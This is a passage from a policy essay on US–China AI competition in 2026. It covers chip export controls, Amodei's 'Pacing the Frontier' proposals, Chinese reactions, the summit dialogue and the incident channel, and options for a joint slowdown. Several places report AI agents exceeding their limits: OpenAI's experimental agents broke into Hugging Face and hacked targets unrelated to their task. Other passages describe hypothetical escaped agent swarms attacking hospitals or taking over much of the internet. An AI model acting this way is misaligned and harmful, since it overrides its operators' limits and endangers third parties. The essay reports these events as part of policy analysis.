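The effects of export controls also depend on what they restrict. Refusing to sell China chips gives Huawei more customers, while withholding memory and chipmaking equipment makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Epoch AI's figures suggest that a shortage of memory, rather than customers, is holding Huawei back. The self-reliance objection is therefore a decent argument against banning finished chips but a rather poor one against restricting the tools for making them. An advocate could sensibly support tight controls on equipment and looser ones on chips, but this combination gets little attention because both camps focus on Nvidia.

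There is less evidence on hostility. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that barriers put up in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. However, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes how an influential Chinese technology account summarised Amodei's January essay the day after it appeared. The summary was earnest and accurate, and called him "gentle and elegant", despite his support for the chip controls and his warnings about the Chinese Communist Party. At least some Chinese readers can resent the policy and still take the warnings about AI seriously. But these readers don't set Chinese government policy, and nobody has measured how the controls affected the people who do.

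### Whether the lead goes into caution

Alexander's argument that safety rules won't make America lose the race rests on a comparison with chip controls. Strange Loop Canon's reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarises his estimates that safety rules would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model, while decisions about chip exports could leave the United States with anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times China's compute.

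If AI progress is tenfold a year, losing 2% of one's compute shortens a lead by about three days, while going from a 30-fold compute advantage to a 1.7-fold one shortens it by about 15 months. If Alexander is even roughly right, a politician who opposes safety testing for fear of China but also wants to sell China chips is worrying about the wrong thing.

The reply accepts much of this but argues that he underestimates the burden of rules. Facebook's legal department is about 2.5% of its staff but slows the company down by far more than that, because everyone else has to wait for it. Rules can also pile up, and careful procedures may put off ambitious young engineers. (One reader, who knows many AI researchers, doubted the last point because a lot of them had chosen to work at Anthropic.) The reply still concludes that the chip embargo is probably good, even though it helps Huawei.

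Testing also takes less time than other measures safety advocates want. If a developer needed to stop for six months to understand a dangerous system, as Aschenbrenner imagined, a three-month lead would run out halfway through. Rhodium Group sees this problem as central to the hawks' case. They argue that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely limit itself only if China slows down too, and export controls are a way to slow China down without its agreement.

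That argument works only if the speed limits come, and they mostly haven't. Trump had rejected a slowdown by September, and Graylin and Rosenwasser put American companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $725 billion in 2026, with more than $1 trillion expected in 2027. So far the lead has mostly gone into building more AI, and an advocate who supports the controls to gain time also has to argue at home over how to use it. The spending doesn't show that the controls made anyone hurry, since the companies are also racing one another and would want the chips anyway.

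### Whether to call the controls AI safety

Zilan Qian argues in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* that the label gets in the way of other work with China. A proposal for shared testing standards, for example, may start to look like another way to keep China behind. She quotes a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on where they sit.

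*Export Controls Are AI Safety* accepts that American researchers wrongly assume everyone will support the controls. A Chinese researcher can agree that fewer people should have powerful AI and still object to Americans choosing which people. The essay concludes that controls are safety work that creates winners and losers, and that Americans should stop expecting the losers to help.

The reply has the stronger argument about the definition, because whether a policy reduces the risk of catastrophe doesn't depend on who likes it. A vaccine that a government gave only to its own citizens would still be medicine. But Qian's practical point still holds, because people who hear "AI safety" assume that the work is for everybody as well as that it reduces risk. The controls might turn out to be good for everybody, but that has to be argued, and calling them "AI safety" makes it sound settled.

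The reply also concedes more than its title suggests. It says the safety case for holding back China's frontier models is unclear, because models at the time seemed far from dangerous. That has been harder to believe since Claude Mythos Preview. The reply suggests banning all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to compute over the cloud, with some monitoring for dangerous work. American companies would keep the chips and could cut off a user who tried something alarming.

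This is close to Rhodium Group's transactional scenario and nearly the opposite of what Washington did in November 2026, when it restricted cloud access but left the H200 licences in place. The essay's version has an advantage for someone who worries mainly about an accident or a terrorist, because a cloud provider can see some of what its customers are doing and a chip exporter can't. It offers little to someone who mainly wants China to have less compute, so a supporter's choice between the two policies is a fairly good indication of which worry matters more to them. Chinese companies might refuse such an arrangement anyway, since few firms would want to train their best model on a rival country's computers while someone watched.

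After the H200 decision, a more thorough sceptic argued on the EA Forum that if superintelligence is close, the world needs an international pause, which would require trust that export controls damage. In the sceptic's view, controls make sense only if you are confident that superintelligence built in America would go well. The sceptic preferred the American political system to the Chinese one but still thought that confidence was unfounded.

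The sceptic had a different objection if superintelligence is a long way off. Countries that invade their neighbours become pariahs and lose trade, which gives every country a reason not to invade. The sceptic compared AI chips to steel or oil, which have military uses but which countries normally sell to one another in peacetime. The sceptic argued that by treating China partly like a pariah when it hadn't behaved like one, the United States gave it less reason to avoid becoming one. That would be a serious drawback, given the risk that China invades Taiwan.

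A reader who works on export controls answered that countries often restrict sensitive technology, including fighter jets and rocket parts, without treating the buyer as an outcast. That seems right as a description of normal practice, though AI chips, unlike fighter jets, have thousands of civilian uses. The same reader thought the diplomatic damage was already done, so lifting the controls would give up the advantage without restoring trust. The sceptic replied that trust isn't all or nothing, and that stopping a harm is better than continuing it, even if never doing it would have been best.

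Another reader came closest to the source of the disagreement, arguing that controls help a good deal if America ends up relying on its own lead, because they give it more time to be careful, but might hurt if an agreement with China is possible. This reader thought an agreement unlikely and doubted that easing the controls would do much to bring one about. The sceptic disagreed on both points and feared that the controls could damage any future negotiation, but neither of them argued that Chinese people mattered less.

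## Talks with China and proposals for a joint slowdown

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their leaders met again in November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. So the controls did not stop the two governments from talking, though neither has agreed to limit how fast its companies build AI. Some safety advocates now want such a limit. In a September essay, Amodei called for one and also asked the US government to keep AI chips out of China.

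### What Chinese officials and labs worry about

Chinese officials talk about AI risk, but many of their fears differ from those of AI safety researchers. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay listing six main risks. One was a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) adds that Chen worried about hostile use of AI against China's institutions and ideology, and about the weaknesses it could expose in critical systems. A safety researcher would share his concern about critical systems. But Amodei has written hopefully about AI helping dissidents take power from dictators, which is roughly what Chen wants to prevent.

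Chinese policymakers have also thought about AI escaping human control. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes a 2024 safety framework that addressed autonomous behaviour, a fuller 2025 version on preventing AI from escaping control, and newer rules meant to keep users in control of AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that officials had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. Qiushi, the Communist Party's leading journal, published a warning about AI in November.

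All this makes a negotiator's job easier, because a Chinese official can evidently discuss loss of control in public. It is weaker evidence of what China would concede, since a government gives up very little by publishing a framework. Rules for AI agents are a better sign, because they could reduce Chinese companies' sales. Beijing rejected American calls to slow down at about the same time as Chen published his warning. He may see no contradiction, because an official who fears foreign hackers using AI has good reason to want better Chinese AI soon.

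The two countries can disagree about which models are dangerous. Anthropic's decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview looks like caution to an American safety advocate, but Chinese authorities see closed American models such as Mythos as a national security risk, according to ChinaTechNews. From Beijing's perspective, a rival country's industry is choosing which companies get a powerful hacking tool. Chinese developers defend publishing their models' weights partly by arguing that security teams can inspect the models and adapt them for defence. American safety advocates worry about this openness because anyone can remove the safeguards.

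The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. It is a network of existing Chinese institutions, not a new government laboratory, and mainly represents them abroad. It gives foreign researchers a point of contact, but it cannot order a company such as DeepSeek to delay a model.

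Chinese labs have published little about safety. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 leading labs had released any safety test results. Anthropic competes with these labs, and its count may miss tests they ran but didn't publish. For a joint slowdown, though, unpublished tests are little more useful than no tests. If the United States and China agreed to hold back any model that failed certain tests, American officials would need to see the Chinese results and be able to check them.

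### The call to slow down

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies began signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a public call for slower AI development. A copy of the signatory list posted online by akrolsmir (2026) had 1,134 names and anonymous entries by 28 July. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

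| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

The list of signatories is good evidence that worry had spread well beyond a few safety teams in America. It provides almost no evidence about Chinese labs, since at most 18 signatories could have worked for one. It also includes people who had helped make American policy more competitive. Ben Buchanan, whom Semafor called an architect of the chip controls, signed as a consultant to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance, signed as an OpenAI employee.

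Amodei turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. For years he had thought a pause made little sense because early models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had also worked together with fanatical devotion, hacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

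His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, with close attention to verification. The steps can happen in a different order, and none involves stopping the training of new models.

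The same essay urged the US government to deny China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips in other countries. Amodei might want both pacing and chip controls because a country that slows down while its rival doesn't can't gain more time than its lead before the rival overtakes it. Suppose American labs are three months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. China catches up after six months, in which American labs make three months' worth of progress, so they have gained three extra months. If American labs stop completely, China catches up in three months, and the gain is the same.

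In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an extra year or two, which he thinks would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is almost exactly the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hoped for in May. Sebastian Raschka puts America's current lead in public models at about three months. To get the rest of the time, the United States needs a much bigger lead, or China has to slow down too.

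The arithmetic is a little too pessimistic because China's speed depends partly on America's. Chinese labs learn partly from American models' answers, so slower American progress would slow them too. The public comparison also leaves out companies' unreleased models. But corrections like these are unlikely to turn three months into two years.

### What the November sequel changed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei moved from possible agreements among companies to what American law should require. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a wider system for pacing the frontier.

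He also restated the international step. In September he had written about democracies and authoritarian governments in general, but now he wrote that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls." He praised the White House for agreeing to the incident channel. But he rejected a pause more firmly than before, as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

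In his second "Pacing the Frontier" essay, Dario Amodei supports the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH bills, according to the widely read AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The bills would give Congress power over chip exports, require companies to track their chips and press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has ways to restrain China other than rushing, and that it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

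How far that goes depends on which precautions they have in mind. A three-week delay for outside evaluation uses up about a quarter of a three-month lead. A speed limit on self-improving AI could use up all of it within a year, especially if Chinese labs had no such limit. Amodei's principles for legislation therefore get harder to reconcile with an American lead further down the list.

Mowshowitz is less convinced by Anthropic's "race to the top", the idea that a careful company at the frontier will lead others to adopt better standards. He argues that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic also pushes them towards superintelligence, and he considers its standards badly inadequate anyway. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks his company's record justifies the strategy. He says rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices because job candidates and customers ask for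 them. This argument looks weaker for Chinese labs, which compete much less for the same engineers and which Anthropic won't sell to. They are under pressure to keep up with Anthropic but have little incentive to copy its safety practices.

### How China answered

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog as if it were White House policy. (The words "Cold War script" are the headline's summary of Beijing's reaction.)

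The *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, collected comments from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead, and called the proposal hostile. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

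We can't infer what Chinese researchers in general think from three experts chosen by a state newspaper, but Xiang summarised Amodei's position fairly. That position isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a trade union can strike and negotiate in the same week. But a strike makes sense because it will end when the employer agrees to a deal, and Amodei's phrase about holding the line suggests that the chip controls would continue after China agreed to slow down. China would then have slowed down without getting the chips.

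Liu's comment is the more interesting criticism because it concerns the effect of the essay's language. If Anthropic tells Washington that AI will decide the balance of power, Beijing has good reason to treat Anthropic as part of the American state and DeepSeek as a national asset. A government is unlikely to let foreign evaluators inspect a national asset. The commerce ministry's reply suggests that this had already started to happen. In 2024, Deogin had similarly warned that governments seek an advantage once they see a danger as a matter of national survival.

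Amodei writes this way because American senators who fear China will not vote to limit the pace of AI development unless someone explains how America would stay ahead. But Chinese officials read the same essay, and they are alarmed by the passages that reassure the senators.

Distrust of Anthropic in China predates the pacing essays. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* called the company's May paper on competition with China "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had advised Washington to get tougher instead of supporting dialogue. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that when Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation, many Chinese outlets answered that Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's writing without permission. The technology site 36Kr suspected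 that the company was using the China threat to help itself in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic said it could trace the queries to individual researchers at Chinese labs. Chinese commentators concluded that closed American models expose their users to the companies that own them, and that open models are safer. This matters for any future inspections because a Chinese lab that believes it would hesitate to give an American evaluator any access.

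Some of the distrust comes from people who have worked at Anthropic. According to asiabits' *chinese ai star leaves anthropic over china rhetoric*, the Chinese researcher Yao Shunyu left for Google DeepMind after less than a year. He said he left mainly because Anthropic had called China an "adversarial nation" and banned subsidiaries of Chinese firms. This is only one resignation, but someone like him could have explained each side's labs to the other.

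### What the two governments agreed

On the morning of the September summit in Washington, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him adding that this was China's position too. Two days later, both governments announced a modest agreement on AI.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) agree closely on what the two sides had settled in September, but far less closely on the November meeting in Shenzhen.

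| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI" incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Military AI (November) | Both leaders agreed to keep humans involved | No mention |
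| General safety (November) | Press reports of agreed "minimum guardrails" | Xi said the countries should coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese list calls it AI. The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but in a treaty it could lead one side to think it had limited only superhuman systems and the other to think it had limited chatbots.

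Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

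Even a vague channel could be useful. Suppose a swarm of American agents escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and breaks into hospital computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might reasonably conclude that the US government had ordered it. A call from Washington within the hour, explaining what had happened and how to block the agents, could prevent retaliation. US officials would want to make that call whatever they thought of the Communist Party.

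The obvious weakness is that either side can refuse to answer a call. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September agreement partly addresses this, since the two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more ambitious claim about the November meeting, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the commitment once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major military actions". A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably not the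 second.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Elsewhere Xinhua reports that the two sides "agreed" on an action plan for stable relations, so it probably didn't leave out a military agreement merely to save space. Perhaps Xi expressed a general principle and Bessent heard a military commitment, or the two sides may have reached a private understanding that Beijing did not want to publicise. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work.

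Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more weapons, but it is much less certain that China accepted it.

The "minimum guardrails" are even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish them, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account doesn't use the word "guardrails" or report what happened to the exchange due that month.

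Trump also opposed global rules at Shenzhen on the same day. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for AI to stay under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". So in November 2026 Xi sounded more like the AI safety community than Trump did. Xi risked little by calling for cooperation, because Trump was unlikely to accept. Beijing itself had rejected a slowdown two months earlier.

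The summits show that export controls don't make all talks impossible. The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, and Xi still met Trump on 19 November and asked for cooperation on safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' worries that the new curbs would strain relations, and they may yet do so. Supporters of controls should also be careful about citing that week as evidence for their view, since China didn't give up anything that would slow its AI, and we can't tell whether it would have offered more without the controls.

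### Building a lead and negotiating later

People who want both pressure and agreement disagree mostly about the purpose of the pressure. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win first and then offer China a deal, and Anthropic argued in its May paper that safety talks work best when the United States is far ahead. After Shenzhen, Bessent agreed in part, saying American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

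The plan offers China very little now and a share of AI's benefits later. In theory, verification would be easier than under any other plan, because an overwhelmingly powerful country could insist on inspections. But China would also have less reason to trust the inspectors than under any other plan, because they would come from the country that had just beaten it.

The events of 2026 count slightly against waiting for a huge lead before negotiating. The two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel when American models were only months ahead. Supporters of waiting can answer that these were easy things to agree on, and that China will accept real limits only when it has no hope of winning. That may be right, but the United States would then first need a lead it has not built in four years of chip controls, and the most dangerous period might be over before negotiations started.

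### Trading pressure for a slowdown

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from the objection Xiang raised a few weeks earlier that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein argue that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and should use that threat to get a deal that binds both countries.

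The difference from Amodei's position is small in wording and large in practice. Amodei would keep the controls while seeking coordination. If the threat is to work as a bargain, China must be able to escape the throttling by agreeing to slow down. Compare what Beijing would expect in each case:

| China's choice | Controls stay whatever China does | Controls ease if China agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to slow down | Few chips, full speed | Few chips, full speed |
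| Agree to slow down | Few chips, reduced speed | More chips, reduced speed |

If the United States keeps its export controls whether or not China agrees to a slowdown, China gains only a safer world by agreeing, and it might hope to get that anyway if the United States slows down by itself. If the United States eases the controls in return, China also gets a measurable benefit. It benefits further if the limits are the same for both countries, because its labs could then catch up to the shared limit.

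That second benefit is hard to accept for hawks who fear the Communist Party's power, because the deal gives up the lead that was supposed to contain that power. Those who mainly fear a close race have less reason to object.

The threat will be weak if China doesn't want what the United States is withholding, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s. Chipmaking equipment and rented access to American chips probably matter more to them, but both will become less valuable as Huawei improves. Rhodium Group projects that export policy will make much less difference in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking succeeds, so a threat that could win a good deal in 2027 might win very little by then.

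Washington also has to link its chip rules to the talks. It tightened the rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Bessent didn't describe them as negotiable in his account of it. An American negotiator can still offer to relax a rule already in force, but that offer depends more on trust than a threat does.

The president also has to be able to keep his side of a deal. Trump has reversed his policy on chips more than once, so Chinese officials might expect him to lift controls for a deal and then reimpose them. Congress could block the relief that a president had promised Beijing if it gained power over chip exports, as the AI Overwatch bill would provide. Amodei supports that bill but also wants coordination with China, so he would at least have to persuade Congress to allow an exception.

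Verification is a problem for any pacing deal. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to checking promises, and they might work well between American companies. Using them between the US and China would mean putting METR's staff inside DeepSeek and Chinese inspectors inside Anthropic. The US government would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, given that its short-lived order in June covered even Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Each country could instead use its own evaluators and exchange results, but then each would have to trust the other's government.

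Inspectors could more easily count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. These checks would be better at revealing a large secret training run than a small improvement in algorithms. They would also suit the bargain, because if China received more chips in stages, the United States could stop deliveries when inspectors found discrepancies, though it couldn't get back the chips it had already sent. Renting China the extra compute would solve that problem, but Chinese labs would have to trust American data centres, and they have reason not to.

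### A treaty or a ban

Pause AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute want governments to agree not to build superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. Many forum users who want a global pause would presumably support some version of such an agreement.

On paper, a fixed ceiling on AI capabilities is the fairest offer to China, because it would let China catch up with the United States and then hold both countries at the same level. A pacing deal that slowed both equally would keep China a few months behind for as long as it lasted. A ceiling would also protect the Chinese Communist Party from the loss of control over AI that Chinese officials say they worry about, and from an American superintelligence, which probably worries them more.

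A treaty limit on compute is easier to check than a limit on intelligence, but it would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, a lab could train an equally capable model with one twenty-seventh of the compute after three years. Eventually inspectors would be looking for clusters small enough to hide in an ordinary office building. A ban could therefore gain several years fairly reliably, but it would get harder to enforce the longer it lasted. Inspectors would also have to find any servers smuggled into China despite American controls.

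Supporters can answer that a few years would be enough if researchers used them well. They can also repeat Tegmark's argument that a country would be foolish to cheat if it believed superintelligence would escape its own control. That argument depends on what leaders believe, and in 2026 neither country's leader acted as if he held that belief. Trump rejected global rules and Beijing rejected slowing down. Amodei, who is far more worried than either leader appears to be, still considers stopping infeasible.

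### Keeping safety talks apart from the rest

Other advocates would leave chips and limits out of the talks and discuss only dangers that neither country wants. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* supports some institutions restricting chips while others talk to Chinese developers. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share safety methods even without an agreement. Bessent similarly defended the understanding on military AI, saying it had nothing to do with competition.

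This approach offers China safety research, warnings about runaway AI systems and a lower risk of accidental war. Most of it needs little verification, because a government that tells its rival about an escaped AI is protecting itself from retaliation, and a lab can try a shared safety test to see if it works. The promise to keep humans in military decisions does need verification. A government can count a rival's missiles by satellite, but it can't use one to check whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or approved it without reading it.

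The main limitation of the talks is that a hotline doesn't slow AI development or require either government to give up anything it wants. If Amodei is right that AI may soon improve faster than anyone can control it, the two countries could end up able to tell each other about disasters but not to prevent them. Talks might still build enough trust for a larger agreement, but the dialogue is too new to show whether they will.

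It is also hard to keep AI safety separate from chip policy and trade. Zilan Qian has warned that Chinese researchers may see shared testing standards as another way of holding China back, even if Americans sincerely separate them from chip policy. The two governments did not keep these subjects separate in September. Bessent negotiated the incident channel before the summit, in talks with the same Chinese officials who handle trade. The AI dialogue comes seventh in Xinhua's list of eight results, after tariffs and drug enforcement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle the tariff truce, and the United States is asking the G20 not to govern AI.
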